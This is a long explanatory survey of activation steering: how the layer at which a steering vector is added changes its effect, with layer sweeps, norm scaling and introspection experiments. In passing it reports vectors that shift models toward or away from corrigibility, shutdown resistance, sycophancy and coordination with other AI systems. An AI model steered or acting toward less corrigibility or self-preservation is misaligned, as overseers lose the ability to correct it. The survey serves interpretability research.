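# How the Effect of a Steering Vector Depends on the Layer Where It Is Added

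## Steering vectors, layers and the residual stream

A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to a language model's internal activations to push its output towards some concept or behaviour, such as flattery, refusal or talk of weddings. This doesn't change the model's weights or the user's prompt. Steering takes little compute and is easy to switch off, and research on it has grown quickly. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 130 papers about steering and closely related methods. Anyone who uses steering has to decide how far through the network to add the vector, and this choice matters a good deal because the same procedure can work at some layers, do nothing at others and damage the text at yet others.

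### Tokens, blocks and the residual stream

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector called its embedding. These vectors pass through a stack of blocks, also called layers. GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 48 blocks and vectors of 1,600 numbers; the more recent OLMo 3 32B has 64 blocks and vectors of 5,120 numbers. Each block has an attention step, which moves information from earlier token positions to later ones, and an MLP step (a small feed-forward network), which works on each position separately.

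A block does not replace the vector it receives. It computes an update and adds that update to the vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream, and at any depth it is simply the embedding plus everything the blocks so far have added. In symbols:

h(k+1) = h(k) + F_k(h(k))

Here h(k) is the stream as it enters block k, and F_k(h(k)) is the update that the block computes. The blocks run from 0 to L−1, so h(0) is the embedding and h(L) is the output of the last block. Because attention mixes token positions, h(k) stands for the streams at all positions. The bare h(k) on the right-hand side is the skip connection, which copies the input unchanged. Each block also normalises its input, rescaling it to a standard length, but most current models do this before computing the update, without changing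 the stream itself.

Whatever a block adds therefore stays in the stream unless a later block removes it. Elhage and colleagues found some MLP neurons whose output weights point almost exactly opposite to their input weights, which hints that these neurons may remove what they detect.

After the last block, the model normalises h(L) once more and multiplies it by a final matrix, the unembedding, which yields a score for each possible next token. In a technique called the logit lens, a researcher applies the same matrix to an intermediate h(k) to see which token scores highest at that depth. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found the technique unreliable on the models BLOOM and GPT Neo, and warned that even where it seems to work, a feature may take a different form at different layers.

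### Making a steering vector

Wehner and colleagues divide steering into two steps: finding out how the model represents a concept, and using that knowledge to change the model's behaviour on new inputs. The two steps can use different layers. The vector is computed from activations at the extraction layer and added to activations at the injection layer.

A vector for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes, shows how both steps work. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, took multiple-choice questions with two possible answers and made two copies of each. One copy ended with the letter of the sycophantic answer and the other with the letter of the opposite answer. They ran both copies through the model, recorded the residual stream at the position of the letter, and averaged over all the pairs:

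v = average of [ a(question, sycophantic letter) − a(question, other letter) ]

where a(·) is the activation at the chosen extraction layer. The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, hence the usual name for the method, difference of means. Because each pair shares its question, most of what is peculiar to that question cancels.

To steer, they added the vector to the stream at every token position after the user's prompt:

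h ← h + αv

The number α is the steering strength. In Llama 2 7B, the vector was added at layer 13, near where a sweep over all layers had shown the largest effects. When asked about eating only dessert at every meal, the model called it a great idea with α = 2 and declined to recommend it with α = −2.

This method grew out of activation addition, which Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) tested on GPT-2-XL in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, using a single pair of prompts such as "Love" and "Hate". Earlier researchers had inserted vectors that they found by gradient descent. Turner and colleagues computed theirs directly, and their algorithm takes the layer and the strength as explicit settings, which they tuned by trial. The choice of injection layer that people who steer models now face goes back to this algorithm. In one test, they added a "wedding" vector at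 each layer in turn and counted completions with wedding-related words. The vector had an effect from the first layer, worked best at layer 6, and then became less effective. At layer 6, more than 90% of completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without steering. The paper also states that middle layers work best, although layer 6 is only one eighth of the way through the model.

### The direct part and the response part

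Why should depth matter at all, if the stream is only a running sum? The answer comes from following the sum to the end. Applying the update rule again and again from layer l to the last block gives

h(L) = h(l) + Σ F_k(h(k)), summed over k = l, …, L−1

He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, derived this formula for image-recognition networks, which have the same kind of skip connection. Now add αv to the stream at layer l, and write h′ for the stream in the steered run. The formula becomes

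h′(L) = h(l) + αv + Σ F_k(h′(k))

Subtracting the unsteered run from the steered one leaves the change that the injection causes at the end of the network:

h′(L) − h(L) = αv + Σ [ F_k(h′(k)) − F_k(h(k)) ]

The term αv is the direct part, the added vector itself, which the skip connections carry forward. The sum is the response part, the total change that the injection causes in the outputs of all later blocks. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) gives nearly the same expression for transformers, with a remainder R(α) for the later blocks. R(α) is the total output of those blocks in the steered run, including what they would have added without steering, so the response part is R(α) − R(0).

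As a made-up example, suppose the stream is a single number, 5, with two blocks to go. Without steering, the blocks add 2 and then 3, and the result is 10. Injecting 4 raises the stream to 9 before those blocks. Because their inputs have changed, the blocks now add 1 and then 6, and the result is 16. The total change is 6. The direct part is the injected 4, and the response part is the change in what the blocks add, (1 − 2) + (6 − 3) = 2.

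The direct part of a steering vector's effect reaches later layers unchanged because each skip connection multiplies the residual stream by exactly one. Kaiming He and colleagues analyzed what happens when skip connections multiply their input by a different factor. If each one multiplied it by 0.9, only about 1.5% of a vector would remain after forty blocks.

The response part has no such guarantee. Later blocks can reinforce the vector, cancel it or turn it into a vector that points in another direction, and their response need not grow in proportion to the strength α. Because each block normalises its input, the later blocks' output stays bounded however large α becomes, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved. At extreme strengths the direct part therefore dominates, and the model's next-token scores approach those of the normalised steering vector alone, whatever the prompt.

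The balance between the two parts depends on where the vector is added. In a 48-block model, 42 blocks can respond to a vector added at h(6), but only one can respond to a vector added at h(47). A vector added at h(48), after the last block, has only its direct part and can change the output only through the final normalisation and the unembedding. A late vector therefore has to favour the right tokens more or less by itself.

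*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) examined a vector added just before the last block of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and trained to improve mathematical reasoning. It found that the vector acted partly through that block's MLP and partly by directly affecting the unembedding, with attention playing little role. In Llama 3.1 8B, a comparable vector kept about 70% of its benefit when it bypassed the attention step.

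When a steering vector is added further from the last layer, most of its effect can come from the response part. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) studied vectors that make models refuse requests. For Llama 3.2 3B, applying the logit lens to the difference-of-means vector, which shows only the direct part, gave no sensible reading, but meaningful tokens appeared once the researchers followed the vector through the later attention heads.

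Later blocks can also respond strongly to the added vector. *One Model, Many Minds* (2026) measured the angle between the steered and unsteered streams at the last token, and found about 12 degrees at the steering layer and over 40 at the final one. If the later blocks had not responded, the angle should have shrunk, because the stream usually grows longer with depth and a fixed addition then turns it less. The measurement does not show whether the later blocks pushed the stream further along the steering vector or in some other direction, which matters for steering.

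At token positions without the added vector, the effect consists entirely of the response part, because the injection can reach them only through attention. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, added a vector to the tokens of one of them, and asked the model which sentence they had altered. When they added the vector after the first block, the model answered correctly 89.6% of the time. When they added it six blocks later, at the same strength relative to the stream, accuracy fell to 37.7%, compared with 11.1% for guessing. The task was to locate a disturbance, and half the vectors were random directions, so the result is weak evidence about the best layer for steering towards a concept. It does show that moving the injection by less than a tenth of the network's depth can greatly change its effect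 at a distant token.

Any such split is exact for the residual stream but only approximate for the token scores, because the final normalisation divides by the length of the whole stream, which depends on both parts.

### Three questions about depth

The injection window is the set of layers where steering has a clear effect for a given concept, vector and strength. Researchers usually look for it with a same-layer sweep, steering at each layer in turn with a vector extracted from that layer. We can expect limits on both sides of the window, because a vector added early passes through many blocks that may distort it, and a vector added late leaves few blocks to turn an abstract concept into suitable words.

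It makes sense to add a steering vector at a layer other than the one it came from, because all layers add to the same residual stream. A vector from layer 13 has the right number of entries for layer 20 and uses the same coordinates. Experiments are needed to show whether the blocks after layer 20 process it as the same concept.

The hardest question is whether a window shows that the concept keeps one direction across those layers. The standard measure of agreement between two directions is cosine similarity,

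cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. In a space of 5,120 dimensions, two random directions typically score within a few hundredths of zero. Activations do not spread evenly over the space, however, so vectors for unrelated concepts can score well above that.

A same-layer sweep cannot show whether a concept keeps the same direction across layers, because it uses a new vector at every layer and would give a wide window even if the direction turned steadily. A window for one fixed vector is more informative, but still ambiguous. If a vector from layer 13 also steers when a researcher adds it at layer 8, the concept may already have that direction at layer 8. Alternatively, layer 8 may represent the concept quite differently or not at all, and the skip connections may simply carry the vector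 up to layer 13, where the blocks can use it. A vector may also stop working at layer 20 even though the concept's direction is unchanged, because the blocks that would have acted on it have already run.

### What a layer number means

Papers number layers differently, so a reader comparing them can easily be off by one or two layers. Rubin and colleagues count blocks from 0 and add the vector after the chosen block, so their layer 6 lies after seven blocks. Turner and colleagues add it to the layer's input, and *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) also intervenes on the stream entering a layer. In *Say What You Know* (2026), layer 0 is the embedding and the higher numbers are block outputs. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the list of hidden states that its widely used library returns begins with the embedding, if the model has one. Entry 6 is then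 the output of the sixth block, which a paper counting from 0 would call block 5.

An error of one layer hardly matters in the middle of a broad window, though it can matter at the edge of a narrow one. Differences in model size matter more. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) used layer 15 for every model it tested, following earlier work that had steered in mid-network, and did not search for a better layer. Its models had between 28 and 42 layers, so layer 15 was 54% of the way through the shallowest and 36% of the way through the deepest. When comparing models, it is safer to give depth as a fraction of the total number of blocks.

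Values of α are also hard to compare. Panickssery and colleagues multiply α by a vector whose length depends on the extraction layer, while Rubin and colleagues scale the vector so that at α = 1 it is as long as a typical token's residual stream vector at the injection layer. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) found that the lengths of its raw vectors varied more than a hundredfold across layers, so a sweep that holds α fixed may apply very different steering strengths at different layers.

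## Where steering works when every layer uses its own vector

### Behaviours tested by multiple choice

Later researchers usually start from a 2023 same-layer sweep of contrastive activation addition, the method behind the sycophancy vector described above. Panickssery and colleagues ran it on two chat models, Llama 2 7B (32 blocks) and Llama 2 13B (40 blocks), for seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility (accepting changes to one's own goals), survival instinct (resisting shutdown), myopic reward (choosing a smaller reward now over a larger one later) and coordination with other AI systems. At each layer they steered once with strength +1 and once with −1, and measured how much the model's answers shifted on 50 held-out two-choice questions per behaviour.

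The effect was largest around layer 13 in the 7B model (41% of the way through) and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13B model (35–38%). The behaviours peaked at similar layers, but steering changed some much more than others. At layer 13 of the 13B model, adding the corrigibility vector raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Adding the sycophancy vector reduced the probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60.

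Panickssery and colleagues also plotted the activations for each dataset in two dimensions. The points always separated by answer letter, A or B, but they separated by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the model's layers, often quite suddenly. For refusal in the 7B model, the separation was absent at layer 9 and visible at layer 10. Steering had its largest effect about three layers later.

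Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, extended the test to 40 datasets, most of them about personality traits, political views or attitudes towards AI. They took the difference between the model's scores for the matching and the opposite answer, and defined steerability as the slope of that difference as the steering strength rises from −1.5 to 1.5. In their sweep, the best layer was again 13 for Llama 2 7B, and it was 21 of 40 for Qwen 1.5 14B. They used these two layers in all later experiments. Further sweeps gave layer 30 of 80 for Llama 2 70B and layer 14 of 26 for Gemma 2 2B.

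Steering worked badly on many of the 40 datasets, but probably not because layers 13 and 21 were the wrong choice for them. Tan and colleagues repeated the sweep on the worst datasets and found the same best layer in almost every case.

This uniformity is a little odd, because Tan and colleagues had expected steering to work best at the layer whose level of abstraction matches the concept, and an interest in music is presumably less abstract than a belief in utilitarianism. But the datasets all share a format. The researchers took each vector from the position of the answer letter and measured its effect on the choice between two letters. Layer 13 may therefore be where Llama 2 7B turns a judgement about the options into a letter, whatever the question is about. The vectors also seem to encode something besides the behaviour, since many worked much better when the matching answer was a particular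 letter, or "Yes" rather than "No", even though the researchers had balanced the answer options.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, retested the original seven behaviours on four models of similar size. Raj first tested every layer at strengths −1 and +1, then tested the nine layers around the best one at a range of strengths from −2 to 2, and chose the layer with the largest combined gain in both directions. In Llama 2 7B this was layer 13 for five behaviours, layer 12 for sycophancy and layer 11 for survival instinct, which agrees well with the 2023 result. The best layers were 12–16 in Llama 3.1 8B and 13–15 in Mistral 7B, which both have 32 blocks. In Qwen2.5 7B they were clearly later, at 17–19, even though the model has only 28 blocks.

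The effect at these layers depends on the direction of the added vector. At the layers and strengths that Raj selected, the behaviour vectors changed the probability of the target answer by an average of 0.124 on held-out questions, while random directions of the same length changed it by about 0.001.

The best layer seems to depend more on model family than on size. It is between about 34% and 41% of depth in all three sizes of Llama 2, but past the middle in both Qwen models. We can't tell from these sweeps why the families differ.

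### Behaviours tested in free text

A multiple-choice question measures a steering vector's effect on a single token. When a model writes freely, the vector has to steer the whole answer without garbling it, so scoring a layer sweep on free text is a useful check on whether the middle-layer peak comes from the multiple-choice format.

He, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran one such sweep on Gemma 2 2B in *Towards LLM Guardrails via Sparse Representation Steering*, counting how often the model refused malicious requests. They compared contrastive activation addition with their own method, which uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. Ideally, each feature stands for one thing. Their method strengthens the features that appear only in examples of the wanted behaviour, sets those that appear only in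 the opposite examples to zero, and converts the result back into an ordinary activation. Both methods worked best at roughly layers 8 to 13, a little below the layer 14 that Tan and colleagues found for the same model.

The evidence for this peak is weaker than it looks, because Gemma refused 94% of the requests without any steering. In the main experiment, at layer 10, contrastive activation addition raised the refusal rate to 99% and the sparse method raised it to 100%. With 200 prompts, that is an improvement of only about a dozen prompts.

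Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, ran a larger comparison on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B. They steered five of the original behaviours at each layer from 10 to 31, using five strengths per layer. In the free-text part, another model rated how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, and the researchers discarded any setting that produced too many broken answers. The best layer varied by behaviour and model. Because they started at layer 10, they could not have found an earlier window.

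Their results also show that the injection window depends on how the researcher made the vector. For each behaviour, they prompted the model to show it or its opposite and took activations in one of three ways: averaged over the whole response, at the last token of the response, or at the last token before the response. For survival instinct in Qwen3.5 9B, vectors averaged over the response hardly worked at any layer, and even the best layer raised the score only from 0.39 to 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. Vectors from the last token before the response raised it from 0.41 to 0.99. Someone who had tried only averaged vectors could easily have concluded that this behaviour has no injection window in this model.

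For writing style, the useful layers again form a band. *DimSteer* (2026) reports a pilot sweep of six layers between 12 and 25 in Qwen3.5 4B. Layers 18 to 24 gave the best balance between visible style change and fluency, but no single layer was best for every prompt and style. Each layer had only 12 test cases, so the results support a rough band at most.

*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) found a less orderly pattern when it looked for the best layer for four tasks in a Qwen, a Llama and a Mistral model, using vectors confined to directions of low curvature. For refusal, the best layer was 20 in Qwen, 10 in Llama and 8 in Mistral. But even at Qwen's best layer, steering moved 71% of inputs the wrong way, which is worse than chance, so that layer number means very little. The more reliable cases were sentiment in Qwen at layer 21, where no inputs moved the wrong way, and refusal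 in Mistral at layer 8 and sycophancy in Llama at layer 14, where a quarter did. The best layers therefore still differ somewhat between tasks when the failures are set aside.

Steering usually weakens towards the end of the network. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) took vectors from the difference between a fine-tuned model and its original and tested them at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of depth in two small models. Steering worked best at the middle layer and worse at the later ones. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) tested single features from sparse autoencoders in two Gemma 2 models. In the 26-block model, the features were no longer steerable at layer 24. In the 42-block model, most features at layer 36 needed more strength than the experiment allowed. The paper attributes the collapse in the smaller model largely to the residual stream's larger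 norm at that layer, which reduces the effect of adding a vector of the same size. If so, the depth at which steering appears to fail depends partly on the range of strengths tested.

There are exceptions at both early and late layers. The "wedding" vector in GPT-2-XL peaked at layer 6 of 48, while *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that factual concepts such as arithmetic and geography can be steered mainly at late layers. Steering at a poorly chosen layer can also have the opposite of the intended effect. In *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (2024), van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots tried to weaken the coding ability of Llama 2 7B by steering at layer 0, but it improved.

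### Reports about injected concepts

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models can notice steering vectors. Lindsey told the models that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into their activations, and asked whether they detected one. To make a vector for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations just before the model's reply to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words. A trial counted as a success only if the model coherently reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly.

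In Claude Opus 4.1, the success rate peaked at around 20% of trials across 50 concepts, when the injection was about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, the model never reported one. When the injection was in a later layer, the model sometimes mentioned the concept without identifying it as injected. In one case it said it noticed nothing, called its mental state "my typical amphitheaters", and only then reported that something was odd. Success rates in other Claude models also tended to peak in the second half of the network, though not always as sharply.

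The best layer depended on the task. Lindsey also injected the vectors while Opus 4.1 read an unrelated sentence, then asked what word it was thinking about. This again worked best about two thirds of the way up the network. In another test, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word such as "bread" as the model's answer and asked whether it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident, but it accepted the word as its own more often when Lindsey had injected the matching concept over the preceding sentence. This effect peaked slightly above the middle of the network, and injecting at the layer two thirds up was ineffective.

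*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) is a replication with open models that measures detecting an injection separately from naming it. It used 821 concepts with Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B, at depths labelled L20 to L90. Among usable answers, detection peaked at L30 in both models (53.9% in Qwen and 31.7% in Llama). L30 is between about a quarter and a third of the way up, whether the label is a block number or a percentage. Correct naming peaked at L70 in Qwen (13.9%) and at L30 in Llama (12.9%).

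Ordinary steering seems to explain much of Qwen's late peak for naming. Lederman and Mahowald repeated the experiment but stopped the injection before the model began to answer. Detection changed little, but from L50 upwards the model mentioned the injected concept much less often. At L20 to L40, stopping early made no significant difference to how often the model mentioned it. So at late layers, naming depends on a vector that is still pushing the model towards the word as it writes. The peak in Opus 4.1 is more like Qwen's peak for naming than Qwen's peak for detection, because Lindsey's test required the right name as well as a report.

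The detection peak may also partly reflect a tendency to say yes to this sort of question, because at many layers steered models agreed that another model had received an injection as often as they reported their own. L30 in Qwen was less prone to this than many layers, but at the highest strength tested there, Qwen reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of trials and in 16% agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections more often than it made either claim, so it was probably detecting some of them.

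A layer that works well on average can also fail completely for a particular concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 blocks. The model detected them 38% of the time on average. It detected 55 of them, including "garlic" and "thunderstorms", in at least 90% of trials, but never detected 63 others, including "irony" and "mirrors". The paper tested only this layer, so the model may be unable to report those 63 concepts, or a different layer may work better for them.

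### Image content

Vision-language models convert a picture into a series of image tokens, which the language model processes alongside the text. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) steered the image tokens of LLaVA-Next 7B, whose language model has 32 blocks. They made 50 vectors from random pairs of image categories, averaging the image-token activations for each category and subtracting one average from the other. They showed the model a picture from the second category, added the vector at every image token, and asked what the picture showed. When they steered a picture of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza", the model described a picnic, keeping the outdoor setting.

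Another model rated the answers for coherence and for how far they had moved towards the target. Steering worked best at early layers, and its effect declined with depth. To find out why, Rajaram and colleagues set the residual stream at all image tokens to zero, one layer at a time. This ruined the model's descriptions at early layers but hardly affected their coherence after layer 12. By then, attention has apparently copied the necessary image information to the text tokens, so a vector added later changes positions that the model has largely stopped using. The test is incomplete, because a coherent description can still be wrong about the picture.

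This early window therefore depends on the token positions as well as on the kind of concept. A vector for the same image category might still work at a later layer if a researcher added it to the text tokens.

The table gives the best layers as fractions of depth.

| Target | Model | Blocks | Best layers | Share of depth | Source |
|---|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Behaviours, multiple choice | Llama 2 7B | 32 | 13 | 41% | Panickssery and colleagues |
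| Behaviours, multiple choice | Llama 2 13B | 40 | 14–15 | 35–38% | Panickssery and colleagues |
| Behaviours, multiple choice | Llama 2 70B | 80 | 30 | 38% | Tan and colleagues |
| Behaviours, multiple choice | Qwen 1.5 14B | 40 | 21 | 53% | Tan and colleagues |
| Behaviours, multiple choice | Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 14 | 54% | Tan and colleagues |
| Behaviours, multiple choice | Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 12–16 | 38–50% | Raj |
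| Behaviours, multiple choice | Mistral 7B | 32 | 13–15 | 41–47% | Raj |
| Behaviours, multiple choice | Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 17–19 | 61–68% | Raj |
| Refusal, free text | Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 8–13 | 31–50% | Zeqing He and colleagues |
| Self-report: noticing and naming | Claude Opus 4.1 | not public | not public | about 67% | Lindsey |
| Self-report: accepting a planted word | Claude Opus 4.1 | not public | not public | just over 50% | Lindsey |
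| Self-report: noticing only | Qwen3 235B | 94 | L30 | 30–32% | Lederman and Mahowald |
| Self-report: naming | Qwen3 235B | 94 | L70 | 70–74% | Lederman and Mahowald |
| Self-report: noticing, and naming | Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | L30 | 24–30% | Lederman and Mahowald |
| Image content, at image tokens | LLaVA-Next 7B | 32 | early | mostly below 38% | Rajaram and colleagues |

The best layers for steering behaviours are mostly between a third and two thirds of the way through the model, and those for self-reports are spread more widely. Differences between rows can't safely be attributed to the concepts, because the model, the scoring and the token positions usually change along with the target. Comparisons within one model are safer, and in Opus 4.1 and Qwen3 235B the best layer changes with the task.

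### What moving both layers together hides

When a same-layer sweep moves from layer 13 to layer 20, the vector comes from a different layer and seven fewer blocks process it after it is added. Lindsey notes that, for Opus 4.1, a peak may reflect where the model represents the concept, how later layers process it, or both.

Let E(e, i) be the effect of a vector extracted at layer e and injected at layer i. A same-layer sweep measures only the diagonal entries, E(0, 0), E(1, 1) and so on. In a 32-layer model, these are 32 of the 1,024 combinations.

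The peak on the diagonal can lie at a layer that is best in neither respect. Imagine that the effect is the quality of the vector multiplied by how well later layers use it, with these invented values:

| Layer | Quality of the vector | Use by later layers | Effect in the sweep |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| 15 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |

Layer 15 scores highest in the sweep, although the best vector comes from layer 20 and the best place to inject is layer 10. Injecting the layer 20 vector at layer 10 would give 0.9, two and a half times the best result in the sweep. In a real model, the two may not combine this well, because a vector from layer 20 may represent something different when added at layer 10.

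One way to separate the two factors is to measure how well a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations, can read a concept at each layer. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) did this for three models that take several kinds of input. The best layer for the probe ranged from 29% to 100% of depth, while the best layer for steering stayed between 48% and 74%. The paper proposes that steering works in proportion to how readable the concept is and how much the later layers can still change, much like the product in the table.

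The evidence for this formula is mixed. For Phi-4-Multimodal, it predicted a peak at layer 16, and the measured peak was at layer 15. But the researchers fitted two parameters separately for each model, so a close match on a single number is weak evidence. For MiniCPM, the concept was most readable at layer 10 and the formula predicted an early peak, but steering worked best at layer 19, nine layers later than predicted.

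Other results suggest that readability alone does not determine where steering works best. In LLaVA-Next, probes could identify the image category throughout the network, even at depths where steering the image tokens had little effect. In *Narrow Finetuning*, the tokens read from the vectors were more relevant to the fine-tuning topic at deeper layers, but steering was weaker there. Still, a readable concept does not guarantee a good steering vector, because a probe can succeed by using any feature that correlates with the concept, including one the model does not use.

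Raj added the vector for one behaviour and measured its effect on another, at seven depths and always at the same strength relative to the residual stream. Averaged over four models, these side effects were largest at about 42% of depth, where they moved the answers by 0.036, compared with 0.006 to 0.016 at the other depths. In the Llama and Mistral models, vectors for the measured behaviour itself also have their largest effect near that depth. A possible explanation is that the later layers are especially responsive to a vector added there. The result doesn't prove this, because some of the behaviours overlap and each vector still came from the layer where Raj added it.

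The clearest evidence that later layers matter comes from the two sentence tasks in Opus 4.1. In both, Lindsey made the concept vectors the same way and injected them over the tokens of a sentence, and only what followed differed. Asking the model what it was thinking about worked best two thirds of the way up, while getting it to accept a planted word worked best just above the middle. If the quality of the vectors alone set the peak, both tasks would have peaked at the same layer, so the difference must come from how the model used the vectors. How much the quality of the vectors contributes to either peak is still unknown, because each vector was tested only at the layer it came from.

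## How strength and scoring change the apparent best layer

A researcher running a layer sweep can also pick the wrong layer for reasons mostly unrelated to the concept. If the researcher uses the same strength at every layer, the vector may be too weak at some layers and strong enough to make the text incoherent at others. The result also depends on how the researcher defines success, which might be a different answer letter, a particular word or a fluent paragraph about the concept.

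### The same vector becomes a smaller push

The residual stream usually gets longer as it passes through the model. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual Stream Norms Grow Exponentially over the Forward Pass*, measured its norm (its length as a vector) in GPT-2-XL. They found that it grew by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, making the stream nearly five times as long. They suspect this growth helps the model reduce the influence of earlier information. Each block receives only a normalised copy of the stream, so it can't easily cancel an earlier vector exactly, but it can make that vector relatively small by adding longer ones. In some models from the research group EleutherAI, the norm shrank instead.

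Suppose, with invented numbers, that a steering vector has length 10. At a layer where the stream has norm 20, the vector is 50% as long as the stream. At a later layer where the stream has norm 100, it is only 10% as long. If the vector is perpendicular to the stream, adding it turns the stream by about 27 degrees at the first layer and by about 6 degrees at the second. The next block normalises its input, so this turn is nearly all it can respond to. Raj measures the size of the push relative to the stream as

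η = |α| · |v| / r

where |v| is the length of the steering vector and r is the average norm of the unsteered stream at that layer.

Vectors made by difference of means tend to get longer with depth, as the stream does, so a fixed α doesn't necessarily push less at later layers, as it would if |v| stayed the same. If the raw vector in the example grew from 10 to 50 while the stream grew from 20 to 100, α = 1 would give a push of 50% of the stream's length at both layers.

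The vector can even grow faster than the stream. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5 7B to prefer owls and measured how far this had moved the activations along a shared owl direction. The length of the shift was about 11 or 12 at layer 8, about 50 at layer 16 and more than 150 at layer 24. Relative to the stream, it was also smallest at layer 8. With these vectors, a constant α would push harder at the later layers. But they come from comparing two models, and a vector that compares two sets of prompts may grow at a different rate.

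This problem affects the best-known sweep. Panickssery and colleagues scaled the vectors for different behaviours to the same length within each layer, but let that length vary naturally between layers. They used the same multiplier at every layer to find the best one, then tried other multipliers only at that layer. They acknowledge that this could have skewed the result, because different layers may need different strengths.

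### Scaling the strength to each layer

One remedy is to scale the vector to the same fraction of the activation norm at every layer. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) describes this approach, on the grounds that a single fixed strength can be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another. It tests strengths from 0 to 1 times the norm of each token's activation, in steps of 0.1.

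*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) measured strength in multiples of the steering vector's norm instead of the stream's. At layers 22 to 24, the stream's norm was about 244 to 391, while the vectors' norms were only 33 to 59. A vector scaled to the stream's norm would have been about seven times as large as any difference in the data, and the researchers expected it to produce broken text.

Setting the strength to the same fraction of the stream's norm at each layer doesn't guarantee equal effects either. In *Look Before You Steer*, the single features stopped working at layer 24 of the smaller Gemma 2 model because the push there was too strong. The experiment scaled its strengths by the stream's norm, which was about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24, so the vectors were about 2.5 times as long at layer 24. The text became incoherent, even though the push was no bigger relative to the stream.

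The direct part of the steering effect is the added vector itself, which the residual stream carries to the end at full length. Suppose the stream has length 20 at an early layer and 100 at a late one. Vectors scaled to half the stream's length would then have lengths 10 and 50, and the late one would still be five times as long at the end. Scaling by the stream's norm favours late layers in this respect. A fixed length instead gives vectors added early more influence on the next block, because they are larger relative to the stream. Neither rule treats all depths alike, so a sweep needs several strengths whichever one it uses.

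The owl study contains one of the most thorough sweeps of this kind. At each of the 28 layers of Qwen2.5 7B, Vo and colleagues computed the average difference between three owl-preferring copies and the original model. They added this vector to the original model at every token it generated, at 46%, 70% or 93% of the stream's mean norm. Then they asked the model to choose an animal and counted the answers that mentioned an owl. Without steering, none of 300 answers did. At the highest of the three strengths, the results were:

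| Layer | Answers mentioning an owl |
|---|---:|
| 1–20 | 2% or less |
| 21 | 12% |
| 22 | 20% |
| 23 | 30% |
| 24 | 72% |
| 25 | 80% |
| 26 | 98% |
| 27 | 51% |
| 28 | 8% |

Random vectors of the same length produced owls in at most 3.7% of answers at any layer. At layer 16 the vector still shortened answers to 86% of their normal length, compared with 81% at layer 26, so a lack of force doesn't explain its failure at earlier layers. Vo and colleagues can't explain the drop after layer 26. The stream's norm falls from 411 at layer 27 to 285 at layer 28, but they reduced the strength in proportion.

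Layer 26 is much later than layers 17 to 19, which Raj found for the same model. We can't attribute the difference to the scaling, because the two studies also used different vectors, behaviours and scores, and Vo and colleagues did not repeat their sweep with a fixed length.

Their other vectors show that the best layer can change with strength even when strength is scaled to the stream's norm. One vector was made by comparing prompts about owls with neutral prompts in the original model. At 70% of the norm, it worked best at layer 25, where 94% of answers mentioned an owl. At 93%, its success rate was only 14% at layer 26 and 1% at layer 27, but still 43% at layer 28. Testing only the highest strength would therefore have shown a gap in the middle of the range of effective layers. Another vector, the difference between owls and dolphins, led 10–21% of answers to mention owls when added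 at layers 17 to 20 at 46% of the norm. At 93%, only layer 17 still worked.

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) show how much a hand-picked layer and strength can mislead in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* They steered five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters towards concepts such as Paris. A concept passed if its vector made words for Paris more likely relative to words for a control such as Tokyo, the control's vector did the reverse, and random vectors did neither. They first steered two thirds of the way through the layers, with a vector as long as the residual stream vector. The share of concepts that passed varied erratically with model size, between 25% and 88%.

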